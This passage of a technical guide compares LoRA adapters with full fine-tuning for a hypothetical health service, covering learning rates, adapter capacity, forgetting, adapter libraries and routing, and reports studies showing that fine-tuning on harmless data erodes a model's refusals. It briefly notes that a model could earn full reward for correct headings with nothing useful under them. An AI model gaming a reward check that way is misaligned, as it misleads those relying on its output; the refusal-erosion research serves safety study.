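Alderete and colleagues tested both methods on deciding whether a user's prompt is safe, a task that a public health assistant might need. They used an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once and outputs a label, and a decoder, which generates text one token at a time. Each model had 400 million weights, and both had the same original training data. They trained on 29,095 prompts and repeated most runs with 15 random seeds.

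The decoder classified prompts as safe or unsafe in three ways: through a small added classification layer, by generating a word, or by generating a word followed by a one-sentence reason. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe prompts that the model classified correctly.

| Model and format | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning |
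|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, added layer | Conventional | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.06 |
| Decoder, added layer | Conventional | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.75 |
| Decoder, generated word | Conventional | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.65 |
| Decoder, word and reason | Conventional | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 |
| Encoder, added layer | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at the conventional learning rates, even though its rate was already ten times higher. When the researchers tried six rates for each method on the encoder, both did best at a quarter of their conventional rate, so the ratio of ten held. But at the conventional rate, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best on the validation prompts, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points below its own. Multiplying a published full fine-tuning rate by ten is therefore only a starting point for a search.

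A learning rate that works with one formula for the adapter's strength may be much too high with another. Alderete and colleagues divided α by the square root of the rank, which multiplied BA by 16. At the same rank, the Thinking Machines Lab settings would multiply it by 2.

Adding a written reason after the verdict raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points over the verdict alone, although the researchers had expected longer answers to be harder for LoRA. Full fine-tuning gained 1.27 points, which could be due to chance. The reason must help during training, because the model writes its verdict first and the reason cannot influence it at the time of use. A sentence of the same length with no content brought no gain, so length does not explain the improvement.

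However, the researchers tuned the learning rates only for the encoder. The gain may have come from making up for a poor learning rate on the decoder, so an adapter with a tuned learning rate might gain less.

Both methods did badly on unfamiliar prompts. The trained models wrongly flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 2% to 3% for an 8-billion-parameter model that was prompted to do the task without fine-tuning. A pharmacist's question about how much paracetamol is toxic is one such harmless prompt. For screening requests, the health service should test a larger model with a prompt before it trains a small classifier by either method.

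### Measuring the dataset in bits

To choose a rank, a developer needs to compare the size of the dataset with the capacity of the adapter. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (November 2026) proposes measuring both in bits. Engram sells customised models, so it has an interest in showing that small adapters suffice.

The size of a text x depends on how well the base model already predicts it:

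bits(x) = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the base model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 as 10 bits. Text that the model predicts with certainty counts as 0 bits, because the model has nothing left to learn from it.

Engram's researchers measure an adapter's capacity by training it on synthetic datasets that contain an exact number of bits under the base model. In one run, a rank-6 adapter on a feed-forward network stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes. The researchers also derived a formula for the capacity of a single adapted matrix, but they rely on measurements for whole models because the theory does not cover how layers interact.

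Suppose the health service has 3,000 example summaries averaging 200 tokens, or 600,000 answer tokens. The patient records in the prompts do not count, because the training program calculates the loss only on the answers. If the base model's average loss on them is 1 nat per token, the total is 600,000 nats. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and it equals 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits. The dataset therefore contains

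600,000 × 1.443 ≈ 866,000 bits ≈ 108 kilobytes

Tan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen2.5 make it possible to turn this into a rank. The figure for Llama assumes the same 2 bits per weight that they found on the larger Qwen model:

| Base model | Weights in a rank-1 adapter on all layers | Bits per weight | Capacity in bits | Capacity ÷ dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 2.22 | 1.2 million | 1.4 |
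| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 2.00 | 2.3 million | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 2 (assumed) | 6 million | 6.9 |

The method suggests rank 1, even for a very small base model. The capacity actually needed is probably lower still, because the bit count measures what is needed to memorise every summary word for word. The adapter only has to learn the format, which uses the same headings in all 3,000 examples.

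Rank 1 is less attractive in practice. An adapter approaches its capacity only after long training, and Tan and colleagues' measurements were still rising when they stopped. Lower-rank adapters can also learn more slowly before they reach capacity. When Baseten trained on 25,000 clinical notes, each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009 nats.

Baseten estimates that rank 1 began to level off at around 5,000 examples. It gives answer lengths of both 200 and 1,000 tokens, so this point lies between 1 and 5 million answer tokens. The health service's 600,000 tokens are not far below that range. Rank 8 or 16 would be a sensible first choice, and a rank 1 run for comparison would take little compute. Hugging Face's guide suggests rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning, which makes sense for large general datasets but looks excessive here.

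Researchers disagree about how capacity grows with rank. Engram reports that each additional weight stores less as the rank rises. Tan and colleagues found the opposite on a small model, where storage rose from 2.39 bits per weight at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. The disagreement matters for datasets near an adapter's limit, but rank 8 has ample capacity for these summaries under either result.

An adapter's large capacity is also a privacy problem, because it could memorise patient summaries. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes, nearly a hundred times the size of this dataset. Choosing a low rank would not protect patients, since even a rank-1 adapter has room for every summary in full.

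### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

The training described so far is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when the model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reproduced this result at rank 1 on a different model, SmolLM3-3B, over 500 training steps.

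The explanation lies in how little a score reveals. A common family of methods, policy gradients, calculates each update as

G = S × Adv

S is the direction of weight change that would make the sampled answer more likely. Adv, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The training program can calculate S without the score, so only Adv carries information about the goal. A pass-or-fail score provides about 1 bit per answer, however long the answer is. An example answer in supervised fine-tuning can provide about 1 bit per token.

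In one of the company's experiments, the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each. The scores supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights.

Morris and colleagues tested extremely small adapters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They fixed most of an adapter's structure at random values and shared the few trained numbers across the model. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 10,000 numbers raised it to 95%.

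Thirteen numbers cannot contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The choice of model probably helped. Thinking Machines Lab avoided Qwen2.5 in its main mathematics experiments because the model's original training included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. *Bits That Count* supports this reading. It distinguishes teaching a model an ability it lacks from eliciting one it already has, for which a few bits can be enough.

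Such tiny adapters do not carry over easily to supervised fine-tuning. Baseten used example conversations about insurance products to test LoRA-XS, which trains only a small square matrix between two fixed ones. With Qwen3-32B, LoRA-XS needed rank 1,024 to match ordinary LoRA at rank 64, and at that rank it trained about twice as many weights as the ordinary LoRA.

Reinforcement learning may also store less private data than supervised training. Tan and colleagues used each method to train the same adapter on 2,000 addition problems until accuracy was about equal. The supervised version stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the reinforcement version stored about 57. When they planted random codes in the training answers of another task, reinforcement learning stored none of them. The model never produced the eight-digit codes, and it guessed the two-digit ones too rarely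 to earn more than a few rewards.

Record summaries are a less favourable case. The prompt contains a patient's details, and the model will copy them into many of its sampled answers. Training can then reward those details repeatedly, and Tan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stores answers the model produces often. The fixed format still suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether every heading is present and in order. The program would also need to check the content, or the model could receive the full reward for correct headings with nothing useful under them.

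### What each method forgets

Fine-tuning for one purpose can make a model worse at others. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but mostly because it had learned less. When they plotted learning against forgetting, the two methods fell on the same curve, so LoRA may not prevent forgetting when the adapter learns a lot.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, asked whether two models with equal scores had changed in the same way. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by strength:

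W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ is the strength of that piece. After LoRA training, some of the strongest pieces pointed in new directions, nearly at right angles to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning did not produce them, even where its accuracy was close to LoRA's, as Alderete and colleagues report for six classification tasks.

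Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the new pieces caused forgetting by scaling them down after training. The models became clearly better at predicting the kind of text in their original training data and lost very little performance on the new task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it suggests a possible way to repair an adapter that has damaged general abilities.

These results are compatible with those of Thinking Machines Lab, which measured how well the models learned the new task. Two models can learn a task equally well and still differ in what they have forgotten. The difference grows when a developer trains a model on one task after another. In that setting, LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to perform worse than fully fine-tuned ones. The health service should therefore train each of its three adapters from the original base model, rather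 than train one adapter on public enquiries, then clinical questions, then summaries.

Forgetting may also affect subjects unrelated to medicine. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical examination questions and tested it on 57 subjects. Below a critical rank, forgetting was uniform across subjects, while above it, forgetting depended on how close a subject was to the training material. A test set for the clinicians' adapter should include some questions from outside medicine, along with separate checks that the model still refuses what it should.

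An adapter can make a model worse at other tasks, but only while it is active. If an adapter for clinicians makes the model worse at arithmetic, a public assistant that uses the same model without the adapter is unaffected.

### When full fine-tuning is worth its cost

Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than LoRA training because it has to store a gradient and running averages for every weight. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, while LoRA training needs only slightly more than running it.

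LoRA also needs less computation. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to calculate the output, N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and N² to calculate the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last of these and adds 6Nr for its two thin matrices, so the ratio is

(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N²

For N = 4,096, LoRA training takes 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears when the rank r exceeds N/6, or about 683. He and colleagues disagree, stating that LoRA adds computation in training as well, most noticeably on a single graphics processor. The figures above leave out the time hardware loses on many small operations, so a short timed run is a better guide than either claim.

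Full fine-tuning is worth considering when the data contains more information than any reasonable adapter could store. Suppose the health service wanted its model to absorb 5 billion tokens of clinical text in a language that the base model handles badly. At 1 bit per token, the text would contain 5 billion bits, more than three times the estimated capacity of a rank-256 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, and unfamiliar text would contain more bits per token. Biderman and colleagues' results on continued pretraining also favour full fine-tuning in this case.

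Full fine-tuning can also make sense for an organisation that has one fixed task, plenty of hardware and no need to switch behaviours, if a tuned adapter still falls short on the organisation's own tests. A lead of a point or two is not enough to settle the choice until both methods have been tuned with the same learning-rate search and run with several random seeds, because Alderete and colleagues saw a lead of that size disappear.

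The health service's three contexts meet none of these conditions. Three fully fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-weight model would take up 48 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, not counting any overhead from serving them separately. Three rank-16 adapters would add about 0.3 gigabytes to a single 16-gigabyte model. If the service needed to teach the model a new language, it could fully fine-tune the base model once and then train all three adapters on that model.

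## Dividing the work among adapters and training each one

The health service's contexts suggest three adapters, but an organisation with dozens of tasks, or with a large store of unlabelled conversations, may have no obvious way to divide the work. It has to decide what each adapter is for before it can choose the training examples, and a poor division can make the library worse than a single adapter trained on everything.

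### What each adapter is for

Developers divide the work in five main ways:

| Division | Example | What speaks for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named task | Summarising a record | A correct answer is easy to define and test | Related tasks can't learn from each other's data |
| User group | Clinicians | The login often identifies the group | Members of a group may want different things |
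| Stage of work | Drafting, then checking | Each stage can have its own procedure | The system may switch at the wrong moment |
| Behaviour | Caution | One adapter can serve many tasks | Several behaviours may have to be active at once |
| Cluster found in the data | Examples that train the model in similar ways | It needs no labels | Nobody may be able to say what the cluster means |

The simplest way to start is to divide the work by named task. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), for example, describes an adapter that classifies UK police incident logs in a set format. The work can also be divided by user, even down to one adapter per person. In *Route to Remember* (2026), each user's adapter stores what the assistant learned in earlier sessions. A third option is to assign adapters to stages of a task, but very short stages are risky. In WeAct, which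 switches adapters during a task, finer divisions were unstable.

Developers should first try dividing training data by its existing labels, if those labels are good. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (Wu, 2026) compared three ways to divide seven sources of training data (five branches of mathematics and two kinds of programming) among four adapters. The first followed the subject labels. For the second, Wu trained briefly on each source, recorded how accuracy changed on all seven, and calculated which sources should help each other. The third spread every source evenly over the four adapters.

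The subject labels gave the highest average accuracy, at 50.4%, compared with 47.9% for the measured grouping and 47.8% for the even spread. Wu trained each grouping only once, so the gap of 2.4 points could partly reflect luck in training. The even spread was also a weak baseline, because its routing rule sent every request to one adapter, which had received only a quarter of the training in that round. The experiment therefore favours labels over measured groupings, but it doesn't show that four adapters perform better than one adapter trained on everything.

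### How a bad division shows

The basic test of a divided library is whether it and its router outperform a single adapter trained on all the data. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) ran this comparison on Llama-2-7B with 12,000 examples from finance, creative writing, programming and mathematics. The single adapter scored 48.1%. Splitting the examples at random and training one adapter on each group lowered the score to 38.3%. Each adapter had seen only part of the data, and the groups had no pattern for a router to learn. Grouping the examples by text similarity raised the score to 53.3%.

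Testing each adapter on the other adapters' questions can reveal an unnecessary division. If the pharmacists' adapter and the doctors' adapter do equally well on both sets of questions, the service can pool their data and maintain one adapter. A division that is too coarse creates conflicts between target answers. For example, one adapter might have to learn both a plain and a technical answer to "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" If nothing in the prompt identifies the reader, each example pushes the weights away from what the other requires, and the adapter may produce an answer that suits neither group of readers.

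More groups help only up to a point. On a mathematics dataset, Sridharan and colleagues found that accuracy rose until there were five groups and then levelled off or fell slightly. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) reports a similar peak for choosing adapters by clusters of sample questions. Too few clusters hid real differences, while too many made each cluster small and noisy. Fewer, larger clusters worked better for unfamiliar requests, and finer clusters worked better for familiar ones.

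### Model-based clustering

Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, start with named tasks and work out which of them should share an adapter. Their method, model-based clustering, uses an adapter's weights as a description of its task:

1. Train a separate adapter on each task, using 40% of the planned training steps.
2. Write all the numbers in each adapter's A and B matrices as one long vector, and compress the vectors with singular value decomposition.
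3. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Sort the tasks into a chosen number of groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Pool the data within each group and train a new adapter on it, using the remaining 60% of the steps.

The method assumes that tasks with similar adapters benefit from shared training. To check this, the researchers trained adapters on pairs of tasks, both separately and together. The more similar the separate adapters were, the more joint training helped, on both base models they tried.

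They then used the method to group 256 tasks, with up to 10,000 examples each, into ten clusters. On ten tests that were not among the training tasks, Microsoft's Phi-2 averaged 63.8 without an adapter, 65.5 with one adapter trained on everything, and 67.1 with the ten cluster adapters. Mistral-7B averaged 63.1 with the single adapter and 64.6 with the cluster adapters.

These scores came from averaging the ten adapters with equal weights. Arrow, a method that chooses adapters for each token, changed the result by only +0.3 points on Phi-2 and −0.7 on Mistral-7B, so the scores did not depend on choosing the right adapter. The experiment therefore shows that a good division can help a model with new tasks, but provides little evidence about switching between conflicting behaviours.

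Much of the gain came from keeping whole tasks together. Adapters trained on ten random groups of tasks scored 66.4 on Phi-2, only 0.7 points below model-based clustering. When individual examples were scattered at random instead, the score was 64.8 after a shorter training run, and the adapters were very similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.27 for model-based clustering. High similarity between finished adapters is thus a convenient warning sign, since a developer can calculate it without any test questions.

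The researchers published their library of single-task adapters. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) used that library and the ten cluster adapters to compare ways of combining adapters.

### ELREA: clustering by gradient

Model-based clustering needs task labels to begin with. ELREA, a method from Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters*, works on individual examples without labels. It groups examples that would change the model in similar ways:

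1. Train one adapter on all the data.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient of this adapter's weights, using the text of the instruction and ignoring the answer.
3. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and scale it to length 1 so that only its direction counts.
4. Cluster the gradients, which usually gives eight to ten groups.
5. Copy the first adapter once for each group and train each copy further on that group's examples.

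When a request arrives, the system calculates its gradient in the same way and finds the cosine similarity with the average direction of each group. These similarities can be almost equal, so the method spreads them out by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. It then turns them into weights that add up to 1:

w_c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j), where s_c = (cos_c − μ) / σ

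The original adapter also contributes, with a weight of 1 minus the highest similarity, so it has more influence when a request resembles none of the groups. Every adapter scores every possible next token. The system multiplies each adapter's scores by its weight, adds them up for each token and picks the token with the highest total.

The table compares both methods with a single adapter and with random groups. The random groups contain whole tasks for model-based clustering and individual examples for ELREA. Scores are percentages.

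| Method and test | Base model | One adapter on all data | Random groups | Automatic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based clustering, ten new tasks | Phi-2 | 65.5 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
| ELREA, mathematics, rank 8 | Gemma 2B | 18.6 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| ELREA, mathematics, rank 64 | Gemma 2B | 26.4 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| ELREA, general reasoning, rank 8 | Gemma 2B | 30.5 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| ELREA, mathematics, rank 8 | Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 | Not tested | 58.6 |

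ELREA beat a single adapter in each case, but random groups came close. This seems to contradict the collapse that Sridharan and colleagues saw with random groups. The results probably differ because the two systems use their adapters differently. ELREA's adapters all start from one trained on the whole dataset, and ELREA combines their predictions, which tends to cancel out individual errors even when the groups are arbitrary. Sridharan and colleagues used a single adapter for each request.

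*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* also reports results with only the highest-weighted adapter active. At rank 8 on the mathematics questions, this setup scored 19.0% against the single adapter's 18.6%, losing most of ELREA's gain. At rank 64 it scored 27.0% and kept most of the gain. A developer who plans to run one adapter per request therefore can't count on the full ELREA result. The advantage also shrank on the larger Gemma model, to 0.5 points at rank 8 and 0.2 at rank 64.

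Running all the adapters uses more memory and computation, and the gradient must be computed before the answer can start. Sridharan and colleagues measured about 2.1 seconds for gradient routing, against 4 milliseconds for a small text classifier. Their method, GradientSpace, uses gradients only to form the groups, then trains a small text classifier to choose one adapter per request. On the mixed data it scored 59.1%, compared with 56.2% for ELREA.

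For the health service, ELREA has the same weakness as the gate in PRISM, the persona system described earlier. Both use only the question, so they can't distinguish a parent from a pharmacist. GradientSpace includes the answers when it forms groups, but its classifier receives only the request. The service therefore has to supply the user's role separately from the text.

### Congressional AI: readable groups and group preferences

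Automatically generated clusters can be hard to explain to the people responsible for a system. *Congressional AI* (Ramji, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes training adapters on data mixtures that a person can name, such as summarisation or dialogue. If an answer goes wrong, a developer can see which adapters produced it and what data they were trained on.

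Ramji sorted 4.7 million examples into 18 task clusters and tested adapters for ten of them on T5-3B, an older Google model. The clusters ranged from 401 examples for creativity to more than a million for translation. For each subject in the MMLU test, the thesis lists the three adapters that most improved on the base model. On clinical knowledge, the top three raised the base model's score by a relative 29% to 31%. The dialogue adapter was among the top three in 27 subjects and the programming adapter in seven.

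The evidence for the design is weak. Ramji picked the best three adapters after seeing the test scores, which a router could not do, and did not train a single adapter on all the data for comparison. Unrelated adapters also often produced identical score changes. On high school computer science, for example, the summarisation, programming and miscellaneous adapters each improved the score by 65%. A shared shift in the model's preferred answer letter could explain this better than three separate skills.

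Ramji also proposes adapters for different groups of people, each trained on that group's survey or preference data. A general question would activate all the adapters, and a question that addressed a particular group would activate only that group's. Ramji did not test this proposal. It assumes that each group has one typical pattern of preferences, and Ramji asks whether that is fair. The health service's division by job role is easier to justify, because a pharmacist's need for dose information comes from the work and the login can confirm the role.

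### Training data for a behaviour adapter

An adapter learns whatever its examples have in common, including features the developer didn't intend. If every technical answer in the clinicians' data is about heart medicine, the adapter may learn to talk about heart medicine. Good training data for a behaviour has four parts.

**Examples in context** are requests of the kind the adapter will receive, each with an answer that shows the intended behaviour. They should cover the range of real requests, including badly written and incomplete ones. The police-log project used 10,000 examples written by a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, and calculated the loss only on the answers.

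Adapters contrast most cleanly when their training examples share the same content and differ only in behaviour. *Aura* (2026), which presents a system that adapts its style to a learner's emotions, generated 500 neutral educational exchanges, rewrote them into 2,500 versions in different styles, and trained each adapter on one style. Because the versions shared the same facts, the adapters' training data differed in little besides style.

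A developer can also show an adapter both versions at once. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example contains a request x, a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻. Training reduces

L = −log σ( λ[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)] ), where Δ(y) = log P_adapted(y | x) − log P_base(y | x)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls as the adapter raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For the public adapter, the plain answer about ibuprofen and warfarin would be the better one and the technical answer the worse one. The clinicians' adapter would use the same pair with the labels swapped.

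An adapter also has to learn when its behaviour should not appear. For example, a cautious assistant shouldn't attach a medical warning to a clinic's opening hours, but if every training example contains a warning, the adapter can't learn from them when to leave it out. PRISM addressed this with its second training term, which kept the adapter close to the base model's answers where the persona had lost.

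**Context distillation**, which PRISM also used, saves staff from writing thousands of answers by hand. The model with instructions in its prompt acts as the teacher. In *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), the teacher receives the full written procedure for a skill, and the adapted model learns to produce the same answer from the task alone. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) saves memory by using one copy of the base model for both teacher and student. The model is the teacher when the adapter is off and the prompt lists character traits, and the student when the adapter is on and the list is removed.

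It matters whose text the student trains on. If it sees only the teacher's answers, it never practises continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write the answer y. The teacher then gives its own probabilities for each token, and training reduces the difference between the two distributions:

Σ_t D( P_adapted(· | x, y_<t), P_base(· | c, x, y_<t) )

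In this formula, c is the teacher's prompt, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. In *Route to Remember*, training on the teacher's answers led to repetition loops and much lower scores. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that the on-policy version also did better at distilling medical and safety system prompts into models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On-policy training is slower because the student has to generate new answers throughout.

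Distillation can also copy the teacher's failures. The health service would train a records adapter because prompting often fails to produce the fixed format, so the same prompt can't supply reliable examples by itself. If 80% of its outputs have the correct format, the service could generate 3,750 summaries, discard the failures automatically and keep 3,000. But the failures are likely to come from the longest and most complicated records. Staff would need to correct those summaries by hand, or the adapter would train mostly on easy cases.

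### Training adapters separately or together

With separate training, each adapter learns only from its own data. A team can replace an adapter for clinicians without changing the others, and patient records never have to be in the same dataset as public enquiries. However, an adapter with few examples can't learn from the data for related tasks.

Joint training lets tasks share what they learn. In Polytropon (Poly), a method that Ostapenko and colleagues included in their comparison, all tasks draw on a small set of shared adapters. The adapter for task t is a weighted sum

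φ_t = z_t1 φ_1 + z_t2 φ_2 + … + z_tK φ_K

and training adjusts the shared adapters φ_1 to φ_K and the weights z at the same time. With eight shared adapters on Phi-2, Poly scored 65.7 and a more flexible variant 65.9, barely above the 65.5 of a single adapter. The 256 separately trained adapters reached 66.6 with Arrow but only 64.8 when the researchers averaged them. Poly's shared adapters have no individual purpose, so for new tasks the researchers could only average them, which may have held back its score.

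Training a router together with the adapters can reduce accuracy. The ELREA experiments included MoLE, which learns separate adapter weights for each layer. At rank 8, MoLE scored 18.0% on the mathematics questions, compared with 18.6% for one ordinary adapter, and it also scored lower at rank 64. The researchers suspect that so many routing decisions were hard to train and that the system overfitted, learning details of the training data that didn't carry over.

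ELREA and GradientSpace start every expert adapter from a shared one, which Sridharan and colleagues found worked better than a random start. A shared start makes sense when the groups need common skills, such as reading mathematical notation. But the health service's three contexts call for opposite behaviours, so experts that started from an adapter trained on all three would each have to unlearn behaviours meant for the others. This is another reason, besides forgetting, to train each adapter from the base model.

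Separately trained adapters should still use the same training procedure. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) describes a library in which all adapters of a given type share one training recipe, so that differences in their behaviour come from the data and not the settings. If the health service gave the clinicians' adapter a higher learning rate than the public one, it couldn't tell whether a change in tone came from the examples or the higher rate.

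### Adapters generated from a description

Some services need too many combinations of behaviour to train an adapter for each. If a customer can turn each of eight safety policies on or off, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets. A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, can generate an adapter for whichever set applies.

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) built such a system for policies on subjects like violence, privacy and misinformation. It takes the written policies and a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which policies are active. A frozen model turns each policy into a vector, and a trained attention layer combines the active ones. A second trained network turns the result into A and B matrices for the attention and feed-forward parts of the language model. Every layer uses the same matrices, which keeps the second network's output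 small.

The training data consists of paired answers to the same harmful request. The language model answers each request four times: with only the relevant policy in its prompt, with no policy, with all policies, and with all except the relevant one. During training the prompt contains no policies, so the generator must produce the right behaviour from the mask. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO. When the relevant policy is active, the answer written with that policy is preferred, and when the policy is off, the preference reverses.

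With every policy on, the generated adapters matched or beat the alternatives. The safety rate below is the percentage of answers that another model, Llama Guard, judged safe:

| Setting | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| All policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Separately fine-tuned model | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Generated adapter, all policies on | 90.1 | 97.6 |
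| Generated adapter, relevant policy off (before DPO) | 83.9 | 90.9 |

The rate was 6 to 7 points lower with the relevant policy switched off. This comparison is only approximate because the last row comes from a version that had not gone through DPO. With the policy off, the rate was still more than 10 points above the base model's. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the original training already makes the model refuse some categories, such as violence, whatever the policy setting.

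The model's written reasoning shows the effect of the switch more directly. On the 7-billion-weight model, turning off the misinformation and privacy policies together cut the number of answers that reasoned about misinformation from 266 to 61, and about privacy from 172 to 81. The count for the sexual content policy, which stayed on, barely changed (97 to 100). But turning off privacy and sexual content raised the misinformation count from 266 to 359. The generator had never trained on pairs of missing policies, so it generalised to new combinations, but with side effects on policies that were left on.

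The generator used an average of 577 tokens per request, compared with 2,082 when all the policies were in the prompt. It avoids storing 256 models, but an operator would still need to test the combinations that customers can select. Pathmanathan and Huang tested new combinations of familiar policies, so it is unclear whether a newly written policy would produce a working adapter. For the health service's three fixed contexts, a generator would add complexity without saving much.

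### Three adapters for the health service

The service can divide two adapters by user group and one by named task. The login separates clinicians from the public, and a button in the records system can identify a request for a summary. Each adapter then needs its own examples and exclusions:

| | Public enquiries | Clinicians | Record summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main examples | Everyday questions with plain, cautious answers | Clinical questions with dose tables, contraindications first, and the reference text in the prompt | Invented records with summaries under the fixed headings |
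| Contrasting examples | Technical answers to the same questions, marked as worse | Simplified answers to the same questions, marked as worse | Conversational summaries of the same records, marked as worse |
| Where the behaviour should not appear | No medical warning on opening hours or appointments | No dose table for questions about rotas or equipment | No full summary when staff ask for one fact from a record |
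| Excluded from the data | Personal dose calculations and identifiable conversations | Doses without support in the reference text | Real patient details and statements missing from the source record |

The records adapter also needs training examples with missing information, because an adapter trained only on complete records may guess what is missing. If a record has no allergy information, the summary should have "not recorded" under the allergies heading.

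Before committing to three adapters, the service should also train a single adapter on all three training sets, with a short label at the start of each prompt to identify the context. The label removes the conflict between plain and technical answers to the same question. If the single adapter passes the same tests, the service will have less to maintain and will not need an adapter router, but it will have to retrain and retest all three behaviours whenever one changes.

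## Keeping unwanted behaviour out of an adapter

Training can put unwanted behaviour into an adapter in two ways. Learning a harmless task, such as summarising, can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests than the base model was. Training on examples with a narrow fault, such as careless medical advice, can also make the model misbehave on subjects the examples don't cover. Unloading the adapter removes both problems, but it also removes the behaviour the adapter was meant to add.

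The health service could have either problem. Its record summaries contain no refusals, so training on them does nothing to preserve the model's refusals. Its clinicians' examples might contain wrong doses that nobody noticed.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

A developer can measure lost refusals by comparing the model's compliance rate, the percentage of harmful requests it answers instead of refusing, before and after training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, after making sure that the data included no harmful requests or refusals. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised the compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 examples, the model complied with 2.4% of harmful requests, but with one trained on 5,000 examples, it complied with 44.8%.

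The result at 100 examples is weak evidence that adapters are safer, because the adapter may have kept the refusals by learning very little. The run made at most 20 weight updates, and its learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, while LoRA usually needs about ten times. The adapted model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 68.6% to 68.2%, while full fine-tuning cut it to 55.0%.

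Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, and Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, measured the same effect while developing remedies for it. All the training data in this table was harmless, and the last two columns give compliance rates in per cent:

| Study | Base model | Training data | Before | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 44.8 |
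| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Alpaca, one pass | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca, one pass | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 50,098 Alpaca examples | 3.0 | 86.7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 dialogue summaries | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1,000 dialogue summaries | 6.4 | 7.3 |

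Figures are comparable only within a row, because each study used its own questions and judged the answers differently. Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance. In the run that reached 86.7%, GPT-4 gave the answers an average harmfulness score of 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many of them were probably mild.

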